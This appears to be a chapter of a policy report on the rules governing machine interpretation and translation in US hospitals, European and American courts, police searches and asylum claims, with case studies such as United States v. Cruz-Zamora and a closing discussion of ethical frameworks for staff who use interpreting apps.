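A hospital could have an interpreter approve each machine-interpreted sentence before a loudspeaker plays it. A California bill, AB 1242, took this approach. This review would catch errors before they did harm, but each turn of the conversation would take longer.

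A monitoring interpreter would be quicker, and this arrangement might satisfy the federal rule because the rule sets no deadline for review. HHS's letter doesn't address the point, and a hospital that relies on this arrangement is taking some legal risk. The monitor should at least be qualified to interpret, even though the regulation specifies a translator.

HHS accepts later review in emergencies, which implies that review normally comes first. Later review also requires audio or a transcript. If the app keeps neither, an interpreter can only go over the important points again with the patient, as she must after an ad hoc interpreter has helped in an emergency.

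### How the federal position has changed

HHS has resisted a ban on automated translation for years. It rejected one in an earlier set of rules under the Act because a ban might "unintentionally stifle innovation", Slator reported.

In May 2024, HHS replaced parts of its 2020 rules under Section 1557. It declined a request to require a human check of every machine translation and required one only in the three cases above. According to National Law Review, it also chose not to require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation. The new rules took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until July 2025 to fully implement the language requirements.

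In its December 2024 letter, HHS wrote that if a technician has to treat someone urgently and no other language help is available, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable". HHS also wrote that where no human review is necessary, the hospital should warn patients that a translation may contain errors.

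Under this advice, a patient should get a warning about a machine-translated parking notice, but the letter doesn't mention one for the technician's urgent questions, where a mistake could kill the patient. The letter is only advice on how HHS understands its rules, and according to a footnote it "does not bind the public". A hospital that gave no warning about the parking notice would therefore be ignoring HHS's advice but not necessarily breaking the regulation.

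In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language. The order also revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organisations they fund. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance in April. In July it suspended LEP.gov, the federal website on language access, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In its letter, HHS had recommended that hospitals use the site to find out which languages people in their state speak.

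The July memo, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), also encouraged agencies to use AI where they still need translations. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025) quotes the memo's phrase "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers". Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) describes the wider aim as cutting multilingual services that the department considers non-essential. The department promised new guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026.

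None of this removes a hospital's duties. The National Health Law Program argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and not to the organisations they fund. The group campaigns for language access, but the regulation supports its view. On 20 July 2026, section 92.201 still contained both the duty to offer a qualified interpreter and the review requirement.

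In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the gender identity provisions of the 2024 rules. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin.

A change to the rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 could matter more. Title VI bans discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Agencies' rules had also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The Department of Justice (2025) removed these provisions from its rules in December 2025, and HHS followed in July 2026. HHS will now use Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence.

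LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, points out that HHS's change affects only Title VI. Section 92.201, which is part of the separate Section 1557 rules, requires hospitals to take reasonable steps, regardless of their intent. A patient who never got an interpreter can therefore still complain to HHS. It is less certain how vigorously HHS will pursue such complaints while the administration is trying to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", as the Department of Justice put it in *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*.

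### California and Texas

States can add their own requirements. AB 1242 would have been the most demanding, but it failed. Assembly Members Nguyen and Lee introduced it in February 2025, and the Assembly passed it. The July 2025 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1242*, would not have counted a person who interprets with a machine or AI as a qualified interpreter unless "a person reviews and appropriately corrects the interpretation" before it reaches its audience. The text did not specify that the reviewer had to be a qualified interpreter.

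A Senate committee held the bill "under submission" on 13 August 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 1242* also records, meaning the committee did not send it on for a vote. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* gives 31 August as the last day of the legislative session, so the bill is effectively dead and its supporters would have to start again. Its definition applied only to language access in the departments of California's Health and Human Services Agency, so the bill would not have set a general standard for private hospitals, although its wording suggests a broader reach.

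The two state laws that National Law Review describes rely on disclosure. California's AB 3030 lets a provider send AI communications that no human has reviewed, as long as they carry a disclaimer. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act requires a disclosure when a provider uses AI in relation to health care services or treatment. It is debatable whether an app that translates a nurse's own words produces an "AI communication" under AB 3030. A cautious hospital would assume that it does and give the disclaimer in the patient's language.

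| Measure | Human review | Telling the patient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, section 92.201 | Required if the text is critical, accuracy is essential or the language is complex | Not required for each use | In force |
| HHS letter, December 2024 | May follow as soon as practicable in an emergency | Warning of possible errors if no review is necessary | Advice only |
| California AB 3030 | Not required | Disclaimer if no human has reviewed the communication | Law |
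| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | No such duty described by National Law Review | Disclosure of AI use | Law |
| California AB 1242 | Required before the words reach the listener | Not part of its definition of an interpreter | Failed in August 2026 |

California has since passed other health care laws on AI, which Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises. AB 1979 requires licensed providers to keep their independent professional judgment when AI informs care. If this covers doctors using an interpreting app, that judgment will help them question an absurd answer but not a fluent mistranslation.

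AB 1609 covers customer-service chatbots at large businesses. When a customer asks for a human during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, or at least an appointment. The law exempts hospital communications about health care services, so it does not help a patient who wants to switch from an interpreting app to a person.

### A discharge conversation in Spanish

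Discharge is a good test of the rules because patients often leave with instructions they don't fully understand. *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites survey figures showing that 30% of adults with limited English who had recently used health care had difficulty understanding a provider's instructions, and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it.

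Suppose a Spanish-speaking man is about to leave a California hospital after treatment for a kidney infection. A nurse has to tell him to take one antibiotic tablet once a day for seven days, and to come back if his fever returns. The hospital receives federal money, so Section 1557 applies. He chats with her in English about baseball, but he may still need help with these instructions, because under the federal definition someone can manage one kind of communication in English and have limited proficiency for another.

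She must offer him a free, qualified interpreter before she explains the medicine. He may already know that he can ask for one, because the hospital has to display notices about language help in English and at least the 15 languages most common among people in the state with limited English. The rules allow a phone interpreter, but they require clear audio "without lags or irregular pauses" and training for the staff who use the service. They set no such technical standard for an interpreting app.

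If he accepts, the interpreter explains the dose and the nurse has met the main requirement. If he says his 14-year-old daughter can interpret instead, the nurse has to refuse, because this is not an emergency. If he prefers his wife, the nurse must first get a qualified interpreter on the line and let him make the request without his wife in the room. His wife must also agree, and the nurse must record the request and the agreement. By then it would usually be easier to let the interpreter continue.

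A patient going home with a course of medication is free to decline the interpreter and ask to use the app on the nurse's tablet. On National Law Review's reading, the hospital still needs a qualified person to review the machine's output, because accuracy is essential in dosing instructions. The emergency exception doesn't apply, because he is well enough to go home. Having an interpreter monitor the conversation by phone might satisfy the rule. Checking a recording the following week would be much harder to defend, because he could have taken the whole course by then.

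The patient also needs written instructions. A qualified translator can prepare them or review a machine's draft. If the machine leaves the English word "once" in the Spanish text, the patient may read it as the Spanish word for eleven. The translator has to correct that before the nurse hands him the sheet.

If the nurse uses the app without human review, California's AB 3030 probably requires a disclaimer. In Texas, the hospital would have to disclose its use of AI. Telling the patient about the machine does not replace the federal duty to offer an interpreter or to review the translation in either state.

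Now suppose his throat starts to swell while he is getting dressed. The nurse can ask through the app whether he has trouble breathing and what he has taken, while a colleague calls an interpreter. HHS's letter supports this if no other language help is available. Once the interpreter joins, she should go over his answers with him, and a qualified translator should check the machine translation as soon as possible. The hospital needs to save the transcript from the start of the emergency so the translator can check it.

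## What the rules require in courts, policing and asylum

In Europe, interpreting in a criminal case is part of the right to a fair trial. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone charged with a crime the free help of an interpreter if they can't understand or speak the language of the court. Directive 2010/64/EU, a European Union law on criminal proceedings, extends this to police questioning and to related conversations with a lawyer. It also requires the interpreting to be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, in particular by ensuring that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves.

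Human interpreters sometimes fall short of this standard. In 2021 Ireland's Court of Appeal overturned a couple's 2019 conviction for female genital mutilation and child cruelty after finding that the translation at their trial was poor, according to The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026).

An asylum interview isn't a criminal proceeding, so neither provision normally applies. EU asylum law gives applicants a separate right to an interpreter.

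### Whether a machine could satisfy the right

Neither the 1950 Convention nor the 2010 directive mentions automatic interpreting. Under the directive, an interpreter can work by phone or video unless fairness requires her to be in the room, and EU countries should try to set up registers of independent, qualified interpreters. Both provisions are worded for human interpreters. A vendor could argue that the quality standard concerns the result, so a machine would be enough if it let a defendant follow the case and answer it.

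Even on the vendor's reading, a court would need evidence that the system met the standard in that language and that kind of hearing. Feinberg and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both tested medical speech, so their results may not carry over to a cross-examination.

The right also depends on somebody noticing bad interpreting. In *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that once the authorities have notice of a problem, they may have to check that the interpreting is adequate as well as appoint an interpreter. Under the directive, suspects must be able to complain about the quality of interpreting. A judge can tell that something is wrong when a machine produces nonsense, but a fluent mistranslation alerts nobody, and the defendant can't complain about an error he doesn't know of. A human interpreter's mistakes can go unnoticed too, but she can realise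 that she has made one and tell the court.

If a suspect and his lawyer use an app to interpret their private talks, the software company may end up with a record of the defence they discussed.

For these reasons, a machine working alone probably can't satisfy either provision in a contested hearing today. Whether a much better machine could is an open legal question.

### The Council of Europe's guidelines

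The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, has a commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), which adopted its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (CEPEJ(2026)2) in June 2026. The 20 guidelines are non-binding advice to courts and prosecutors, but a lawyer could cite them when arguing that a hearing was unfair.

Guideline 4 covers cases where no qualified interpreter is available within a reasonable time, which is when a machine is most tempting. Under it, courts should use alternatives only in exceptional cases and with safeguards. In all the worked examples, people do the interpreting. A court in Vienna that can't find a Somali interpreter appoints one in Berlin, who works remotely. For an urgent hearing that needs interpreting in Tigré, a language of Eritrea and Sudan, the judge appoints a bilingual member of the community, checks their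 independence, keeps the questions short and records the session. For a defendant who speaks only Kyrgyz, one interpreter translates into Russian and a second from Russian into German.

Guideline 4 doesn't rule out a machine, because the list of alternatives is open-ended. But a court would struggle to apply the safeguards to one. The court should verify the language competence, independence and understanding of the role of any interpreter used as an exception, and where applicable have them take an oath. To test an app's Tigré, a judge would need help from a Tigré speaker, who might be able to interpret instead.

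CEPEJ treats the Kyrgyz arrangement as a last resort because each extra step makes errors and shifts in meaning more likely. A cascade system also has extra steps. Some translation software goes through English when it lacks examples of direct translation between two languages, so a court using it for Kyrgyz and German might add a third language without knowing it.

Under Guideline 10, the court should deal with ambiguity openly by asking the speaker, and shouldn't expect interpreters to resolve it. This is hard for current systems. Polish has no articles, so a witness who says "Wziąłem nóż" may mean that he took a knife or that he took the knife, perhaps the one on the evidence table, and the English has to use one article or the other. A qualified interpreter can tell the judge that the Polish is ambiguous, but the software usually picks the likelier article without flagging the ambiguity.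 Under the guidelines, courts should also let interpreters preserve pauses, hesitations and false starts, which a cascade system tends to remove. CEPEJ notes that when a witness is vulnerable, these may be signs of stress rather than evasion.

Under Guideline 14, courts should use automated systems in a "responsible, transparent, and risk-sensitive manner", with "appropriate human oversight". They should also provide ways to verify or correct the output "where necessary", and take particular care with spoken exchanges.

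CEPEJ doesn't define "appropriate human oversight". The term could cover a judge who speaks no Polish but can stop the hearing when the English stops making sense, or a monitoring interpreter who follows every sentence. The judge can't detect an error that sounds plausible, but the interpreter usually can, for the reasons given in the section on overseeing these systems. A court that wanted to save money could rely on the judge alone and say that it had followed the guideline.

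Another passage supports a stricter reading, because it calls for communication comparable to that of a hearing with a professional interpreter in the room, "particularly where interpreting is AI assisted or automated". A court can hardly show that it meets this standard without someone who understands both languages. For testimony, a plea or a judgment, "appropriate" oversight should therefore mean a qualified interpreter who can interrupt, though it could mean much less for directions to a courtroom.

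Under Guideline 15, courts should document the type of interpreting and the general technological setting, and review their practices periodically. A note that the court "used AI interpreting" would be of little use in an appeal two years later, because the product may have changed several times by then. It would be more useful to write down the product, version and languages, and to keep the audio. The guidelines recommend, in their advice on quality assurance, that recordings capture both the original speech and the interpreted version.

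### How the EU AI Act might apply

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system also has duties, including "assigning competent human oversight", as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains.

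Article 14 is more specific than CEPEJ's guideline. The judge in the Polish-speaking defendant's case could stop the system, but he couldn't tell that it had malfunctioned when it chose the wrong article. If Article 14 applies, an arrangement that relies on him alone would be hard to defend.

It is less clear whether this applies to automatic interpreting. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Three of these areas could include automatic interpreting, though translation is not one of the listed uses.

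| Area | Nearest listed use | Argument that it covers interpreting | Argument that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration of justice | Helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law | The judge learns the facts through the machine | "Interpret" here means making sense of the facts, and the system only passes on words |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum claims, including the reliability of evidence | The interview is often the main evidence, and a wrong date can discredit it | The official assesses the claim, and the system doesn't |
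| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence | A translated statement may become evidence | The system doesn't judge whether the speaker is reliable |

The asylum category seems the closest fit, because its listed use covers systems that help examine a claim, and an official can't examine a claim without understanding the applicant. The law-enforcement category is the weakest fit, because translating a witness's words is different from assessing her honesty. A bad translation can still affect that assessment.

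A system in one of these categories can still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds for exemption. A vendor of interpreting software might use two of them, by arguing that the system performs a narrow procedural task or that it only prepares for an assessment that someone else makes. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

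The Act's preamble gives the vendor some support, since it lists the translation of "initial documents" as an example of preparatory work. An official who uses software to get the gist of a file can order a proper translation before deciding anything. But in a live interview, the official questions the applicant on the basis of the machine's output, and may decide the claim on it too. The exemption is for systems that don't materially influence the decision, and a system that interprets the applicant's account plainly can do so.

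The European Commission has tried to clarify the classification in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines its class, and human involvement doesn't take it out of the high-risk class. A court couldn't avoid the duties by adding an interpreter to monitor the system, although the interpreter would help it meet them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a developer also can't rely on a disclaimer if people are realistically going to use the product for a high-risk purpose. A "not for legal proceedings" clause in the terms and conditions would therefore be weak protection for a company that sells to courts.

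The draft may also give public bodies duties they don't expect. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become its "provider" in law. If interpreting an asylum interview is high-risk, an asylum office that used an ordinary chatbot for it could take on duties normally meant for developers, such as technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment.

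None of this guidance binds a court. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

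The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, which would include most interpreting software, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until these duties apply, a court can use automatic interpreting without meeting Article 14. But the right to a fair trial already applies, and would apply even if interpreting turned out not to be high-risk.

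### Police searches with a translation app

American courts have already had to decide what a translation app is good enough for. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, the court considered whether a driver had agreed to a police search. The case partly involved written translation, because the officer typed his questions and the driver read them in Spanish on a screen and answered aloud.

A Kansas state trooper, Ryan Wolting, stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017 over a suspended registration. Wolting spoke no Spanish and used Google Translate on his laptop. He testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and heard "yeah, yeah, go". He found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

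The June 2018 *Memorandum and Order* of the US District Court for the District of Kansas excluded the drugs found in Cruz-Zamora's car from evidence. Google had translated "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which the app translated back into English as "Can I find the car?" An interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. When Wolting, the officer, asked whether he understood, just before the "yes" the government relied on, he said no. The police camera recorded his answers, but nobody kept the typed questions.

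The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and without a record of the questions it couldn't show what he had agreed to. A saved screenshot might have shown what Wolting asked, but not what Cruz-Zamora understood.

The government also argued that the evidence should be admitted because the mistake was Google's. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence to deter police misconduct, but they can make an exception when an officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The government added that an officer who speaks no Spanish couldn't detect a human interpreter's mistakes either.

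That is true, but it doesn't make the two equally reliable. Both interpreters who testified considered a live interpreter the better choice, and Wolting agreed. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use the app to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal, especially when an officer had better options. Wolting testified that he hadn't known he could call an interpreter. The ruling therefore puts some of the burden on police forces to tell officers when interpreters are available.

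A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. The officer there had also got the phrase "Puedo buscar" from Google Translate, and the judge found it reasonable to rely on the translation. But the officer had first asked in English, pointing to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened the trunk. The Kansas judge treated this as a sign that the driver had understood. Neither decision sets a general rule on translation apps, because both depended on what the driver did and what else the officer could have tried.

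A Pennsylvania case from 2018 did involve live translation of speech. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026) describes how a state trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, passed a phone back and forth and waited for Google Translate to translate what each had said. Some of the driver's long answers produced no translation. The translation of another began, "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper used the app to ask for consent to search the luggage and the car, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. In December 2021 the Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld a decision to exclude the evidence, because the driver hadn't knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily consented.

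An interpreter who was collecting warnings about AI wrote that account, so the selection is one-sided. The app is also several years out of date. A current one would probably not produce the bear, which might make such a case harder to win. The judges could see from the output that the conversation had broken down. If the app produced more fluent Spanish and English, a driver who had misunderstood the question would need a bilingual expert and a recording to show it.

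### Mistranslated text in an arrest and an asylum claim

Two well-known cases show how officials can act on a translation they can't check, although both involve only written text and so aren't evidence about automatic interpreting. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours. According to rpstranslations, no officer who could read Arabic had checked the caption before the arrest. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the false translation fitted what the police already feared.

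In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan whose asylum claim a US court had rejected because of a discrepancy between her interviews and her written statement. She had said in the interviews that she went through one event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people. A translator who later reviewed the documents found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

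The substituted "we" was grammatical and plausible, and people noticed it only because it contradicted the interviews. If a machine had also interpreted the interviews and made the same substitution, the accounts would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. The outcome might have been better for her, but the official would have been deciding on a story she hadn't told. If an asylum interview is recorded in the original language, the applicant's lawyer can check a contradiction before an official uses it to reject the claim.

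### What American courts expect

The rules of US federal courts assume a human interpreter. Under the Court Interpreters Act, a judge in a case brought by the federal government must use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available, or another qualified interpreter if not. Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to promise, by oath or affirmation, to translate truly, and software can't make that promise or be held responsible for breaking it.

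Courts have been more open to machine translation of documents. The Orange County Superior Court in California uses AI-assisted translation, and Thomson Reuters describes transparency as part of the court's approach. Thomson Reuters also recommends guidelines, human review and a way for staff and the public to give feedback. One translation provider it quotes insists that a person read and edit the output before anyone relies on it in a legal context. This works for a form, which can wait a day for a translator, but applying the same rule to a live hearing would mean stopping after every answer.

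Documents are also easier for the software to translate than answers in court, which are often only a few words long. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that translation improves with more text because the system has more context.

### Plans in Ireland and Britain

Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4m a year on translation and interpreting, is considering automatic translation to save money (Murphy, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, 2026). Its spending on interpreters has been rising, with €2.99m spent in 2024 and €2.09m in the first half of 2025 alone (Irish Examiner, *Courts Service spent more than €5m on interpreters over last 18 months*, 2025). In 2024 interpreters worked in 76 languages.

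In July 2026 the Courts Service told the Irish Examiner that it was testing an interpreting and translation service, which still needed "further development and evaluation". According to the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*, the Courts Service held back two other AI projects, a staff chatbot and a tool for removing names from judgments, and in June 2026 it judged an AI assistant for judges not fit for purpose.

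The Irish Courts Service's most successful project transcribes recordings of hearings, without translating them. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that tests on audio from courthouses around the country found a word error rate of 2.2%, and that poor sound caused more trouble than Irish accents. The 2.2% doesn't quite match the reported 585 errors in more than 30,000 words, which would be slightly under 2%. Staff and judges are to use the transcripts only for finding passages, and are to check anything important against the audio.

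An Irish judge can do that because he understands the language of the audio, but with a Polish witness he would need an interpreter. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice began testing speech recognition for transcribing extradition judgments at Westminster Magistrates' Court in November 2021. It considered the 94% accuracy too low for a longer trial of the software, a minister, Baroness Levitt, told the House of Lords (quoted in Slator's *Interpreting and language services in the courts Public Services Committee report*). Interpreting software has to recognise words at least as accurately as transcription software and then translate them.

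The €4m figure may also overstate the savings. If a court has a qualified interpreter monitor the machine during testimony, it still has to pay the interpreter. Using the machine at the counter and for routine letters is cheaper. Irish interpreters complain that agencies already save money at their expense. One who earns €22 an hour for court work may get only €11 if the court postpones the case within an hour of its start, The Irish Times reported, and 333 translators signed a petition for minimum standards as the state put out a €75m tender for interpreting. CEPEJ recommends minimum pay for hearings cancelled at short notice. Such low pay for cancelled hearings may reduce the number of available interpreters, and courts may then cite the shortage as a reason to use machines.

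Britain is still bound by the Convention after leaving the EU, so the right to a fair trial applies there too. Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, recalled that in 2018 he had predicted high-quality simultaneous machine translation "within a very few years" (Parallel Parliament, *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report) Debate*, 2025). The Ministry of Justice has since tried automatic interpreting in prisons, in around 100 languages, and Lancaster University is contributing research to the evaluation. The Law Society of England and Wales still holds that interpreting "requires human involvement" and warns of miscarriages of justice without it (Nation.Cymru, *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI*, 2026).

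In Parallel Parliament's *Crown Court Criminal Case Backlog Debate* (2025), a peer relayed a more specific objection from the Chartered Institute of Linguists, a professional body. The institute said that machines work fairly well for German and the main Romance languages, less well for Arabic with its many dialects, and can be nearly useless for many Asian and African languages. It represents people whose work is at stake, but the tests of less common languages are consistent with its claim. A court that approved one system for every language would give a French-speaking defendant a better hearing than a Dinka-speaking one. Approving languages one at a time would avoid this, but the machine would then be available mainly for the languages whose human interpreters are easiest to find.

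## Why compliance does not guarantee responsible use

A hospital or court can comply with the letter of the laws, standards and policies that apply and still harm the people it serves. For example, a rule may cover written text but not speech, or allow a check that comes too late to help the patient.

### How harm can follow when everyone obeys the rules

Suppose a hospital requires a qualified translator to check every machine-translated document. The translator corrects a wrong dose on a Polish discharge sheet before the nurse hands it over. The nurse then explains the dose aloud through an interpreting app, which makes the same mistake. The patient reads poorly, so she follows what she heard. The hospital has still complied with its policy, because the policy covers only documents.

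That example is hypothetical, but real rules leave similar gaps. The US requirement for human review fits documents better than conversations. In England, NHS guidance for primary care advises against machine translation, as Vieira notes, but the advice appears under a principle about translating documents, so a family doctor could conclude that it doesn't apply to spoken conversations.

A check can also come too late to inform the decision. In another invented case, an emergency doctor uses an app at two in the morning to ask a patient about allergies and hears "No allergies". The patient had said "No allergies apart from penicillin", but the app left out the exception, and the doctor gives him a penicillin. A translator reading the transcript at nine finds the omission. If no interpreter was available at two, the hospital has probably followed the federal advice on emergencies, which lets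 the review wait until it is practicable and contains nothing that would prevent such a case.

Other policies rely on a named overseer, usually the doctor or nurse in the room, who often can't judge the output. Vieira's survey provides some evidence of this. Of the 829 respondents who had used machine translation at work, 220 had used it from English into Polish, the most common combination. Only six had Polish as their first language, and it was not among the five most common second languages. Yet 52% rated their confidence in overcoming language barriers with these tools at four or five out of five, and only 15 people had no confidence. A hospital that named these users as overseers would meet a requirement for human oversight, but few of them could catch a plausible error in Polish.

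Telling patients about the machine doesn't help much if they have no good alternative. Suppose a patient reads on a clinic's tablet, in her own language, that a machine will interpret and that she can ask for a person instead. She asks for one at eleven in the morning, and the receptionist says an interpreter is available at four. Her children finish school at three, so she accepts the machine, and the clinic records her consent.

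Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, describes a case of such pressure in written translation. In February 2023, The Guardian reported that the British Home Office wanted refugees to answer more than 50 questions in English within 20 working days. The Home Office recommended online translation tools to those who had difficulty, and warned that it might treat a claim as withdrawn if the applicant didn't return the form. Applicants were free not to use the tools, but those without a translator risked losing their claim.

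A hospital may also test a system properly in one language and then use it in another. For example, a committee might approve a product after a successful pilot in Spanish, and a night nurse might then select Burmese from its menu of 60 languages. If the policy requires only that the hospital validate a product before use, the nurse has complied. Yet Feinberg and colleagues found clinically significant errors in four times as many of Google Translate's Burmese passages as its Spanish ones.

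### What one survey of public services found

Wang calls his study a survey, but it covers news reports rather than people. He searched Google for reports on machine translation in government legal and health services, and discusses six cases from the United States, Britain and Australia.

In 2019, BBC News reported on a staff manual at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which vets refugees. The manual described pasting text into tools such as Google Translate as "the most efficient approach" and let officers decide whether to ask for a human translator. An officer who relied on a mistranslation would have been complying with the manual.

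In the most serious case, two-year-old Awaab Ishak died in England. A telephone interpreting service existed, but a doctor admitted that she had instead used Google Translate to give his family an urgent instruction to go to hospital if he had trouble breathing again. The coroner said the family should have had clear instructions through "an appropriate translator". The inquest found that prolonged exposure to mould had led to his death, so the case doesn't show that a translation error killed him.

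Wang concludes that users and institutions largely overlook the risks. His method can't establish this, because his cases come from newspapers, which report failures, and he didn't ask any users what they knew. The cases are useful as warnings, but they don't show how often such harm occurs, and most involve written text rather than speech. He also searched Google for guidelines in March 2024 and May 2025, and reports a "glaring lack" of them. But he bases his own proposals partly on the SAFE-AI Task Force's guidance, published in June 2024, so the search evidently missed at least one relevant document.

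### Free apps on staff phones

A hospital can buy a secure, well-tested product and still have little control over what staff use. Suppose it puts the product on three password-protected tablets per ward. A nurse whose patient is trying to tell her something uses a free app on her own phone instead. If the app makes a mistake, no log records the conversation. The hospital's monthly report covers only the official product and shows no errors, so the managers conclude that patients are safe.

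Vieira's survey gives some idea of how common this might be. Of the 829 users, 77% had opened a public tool in a browser, while 9% had used a specialised, employer-provided one. Many used machine translation regularly, with 40% doing so at least once a month over the previous year. Vieira warns that personal devices may lack encryption and that browsing history can expose what people typed. He cites a German police officer who accidentally leaked sensitive information while using Google Translate.

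The survey had no direct question about whether employers had forbidden these tools, so it doesn't show how much of the use was unsanctioned. 15% of users said their employer recommended machine translation. Vieira found that surprisingly high, given the NHS advice and statements by some NHS trusts that they didn't use it. He suspects that some respondents took "recommended" to mean what their colleagues normally did. One nurse said the recommended procedure was to call a professional, but bookings rarely matched the times when staff needed one.

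An organisation with no rules on machine translation can truthfully report no breaches, and many organisations may have had none. In an undated post, the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL) describes a freedom of information request to 68 large UK public bodies, all of which replied that they had no policy on machine translation.

All this evidence is British, and the survey is from early 2024. The University of Bristol released the survey data in June 2026 as *AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (2026), along with interviews from late 2024, so other researchers can now examine the answers.

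### Rules, consequences and virtue

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether to judge an act by its results, the duties it respects or the character it expresses. These approaches lead to different advice for a nurse deciding whether to use an interpreting app.

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Suppose 100 patients speak a language for which the hospital has no interpreter. If staff use the app, mistranslation will harm five patients, and if they don't, 20 will come to harm because nobody could talk to them. On these figures, the hospital should use the app. The expected-loss model from the section on choosing between a machine and a human interpreter works the same way.

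As with that model, nobody knows most of the figures, and the error rate changes with the subject, the speaker and each software update. Some of the 100 patients may also know enough English to manage. A policy that benefits most patients may still place nearly all the harm on those who speak one uncommon language.

Deontologists hold that a good result doesn't excuse breaking a duty. Immanuel Kant argued that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In a hospital, duties usually take the form of policies and professional codes, such as a rule against using an interpreting app to obtain consent. A patient can rely on such a rule without having to trust the judgement of whoever is on shift.

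Duties can conflict. A doctor may have promised to treat all patients equally, but she can't do that for a patient she can't talk to. Rules can also be vague. Advice to "avoid" machine translation implies that it is sometimes unavoidable, and leaves a nurse to work out when.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle in Europe and to Confucian and Buddhist thought in Asia, starts from character. Its central idea is practical wisdom, the ability, acquired through long practice, to choose well in a particular situation for a good purpose. That purpose is flourishing, or living well with others, which is more than a quick or pleasant outcome. A nurse with practical wisdom might use the app to tell a frightened patient that an interpreter is on the way. If he then starts to describe chest pain, she would recognise that the conversation has changed and limit the app to urgent questions until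 the interpreter joins.

One argument for relying on virtue in high-risk uses of machine translation came out of research on British public services. Conversations change direction in ways that no policy or risk table can cover, so someone has to judge each one as it unfolds. Convenience also influences people, such as the Pennsylvania trooper who kept using Google Translate after it had produced nonsense. Stopping at that point takes a trained habit. Rules and results still matter on this view, and a good policy helps staff develop judgement through training and regular review of their work.

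This argument is convincing where the warning signs are visible, as they were to the trooper. It is less convincing for errors that sound right, because a wise nurse and a careless one hear the same plausible sentence. The wise nurse may be more likely to ask again, but only if she knows that the app makes such mistakes in that language.

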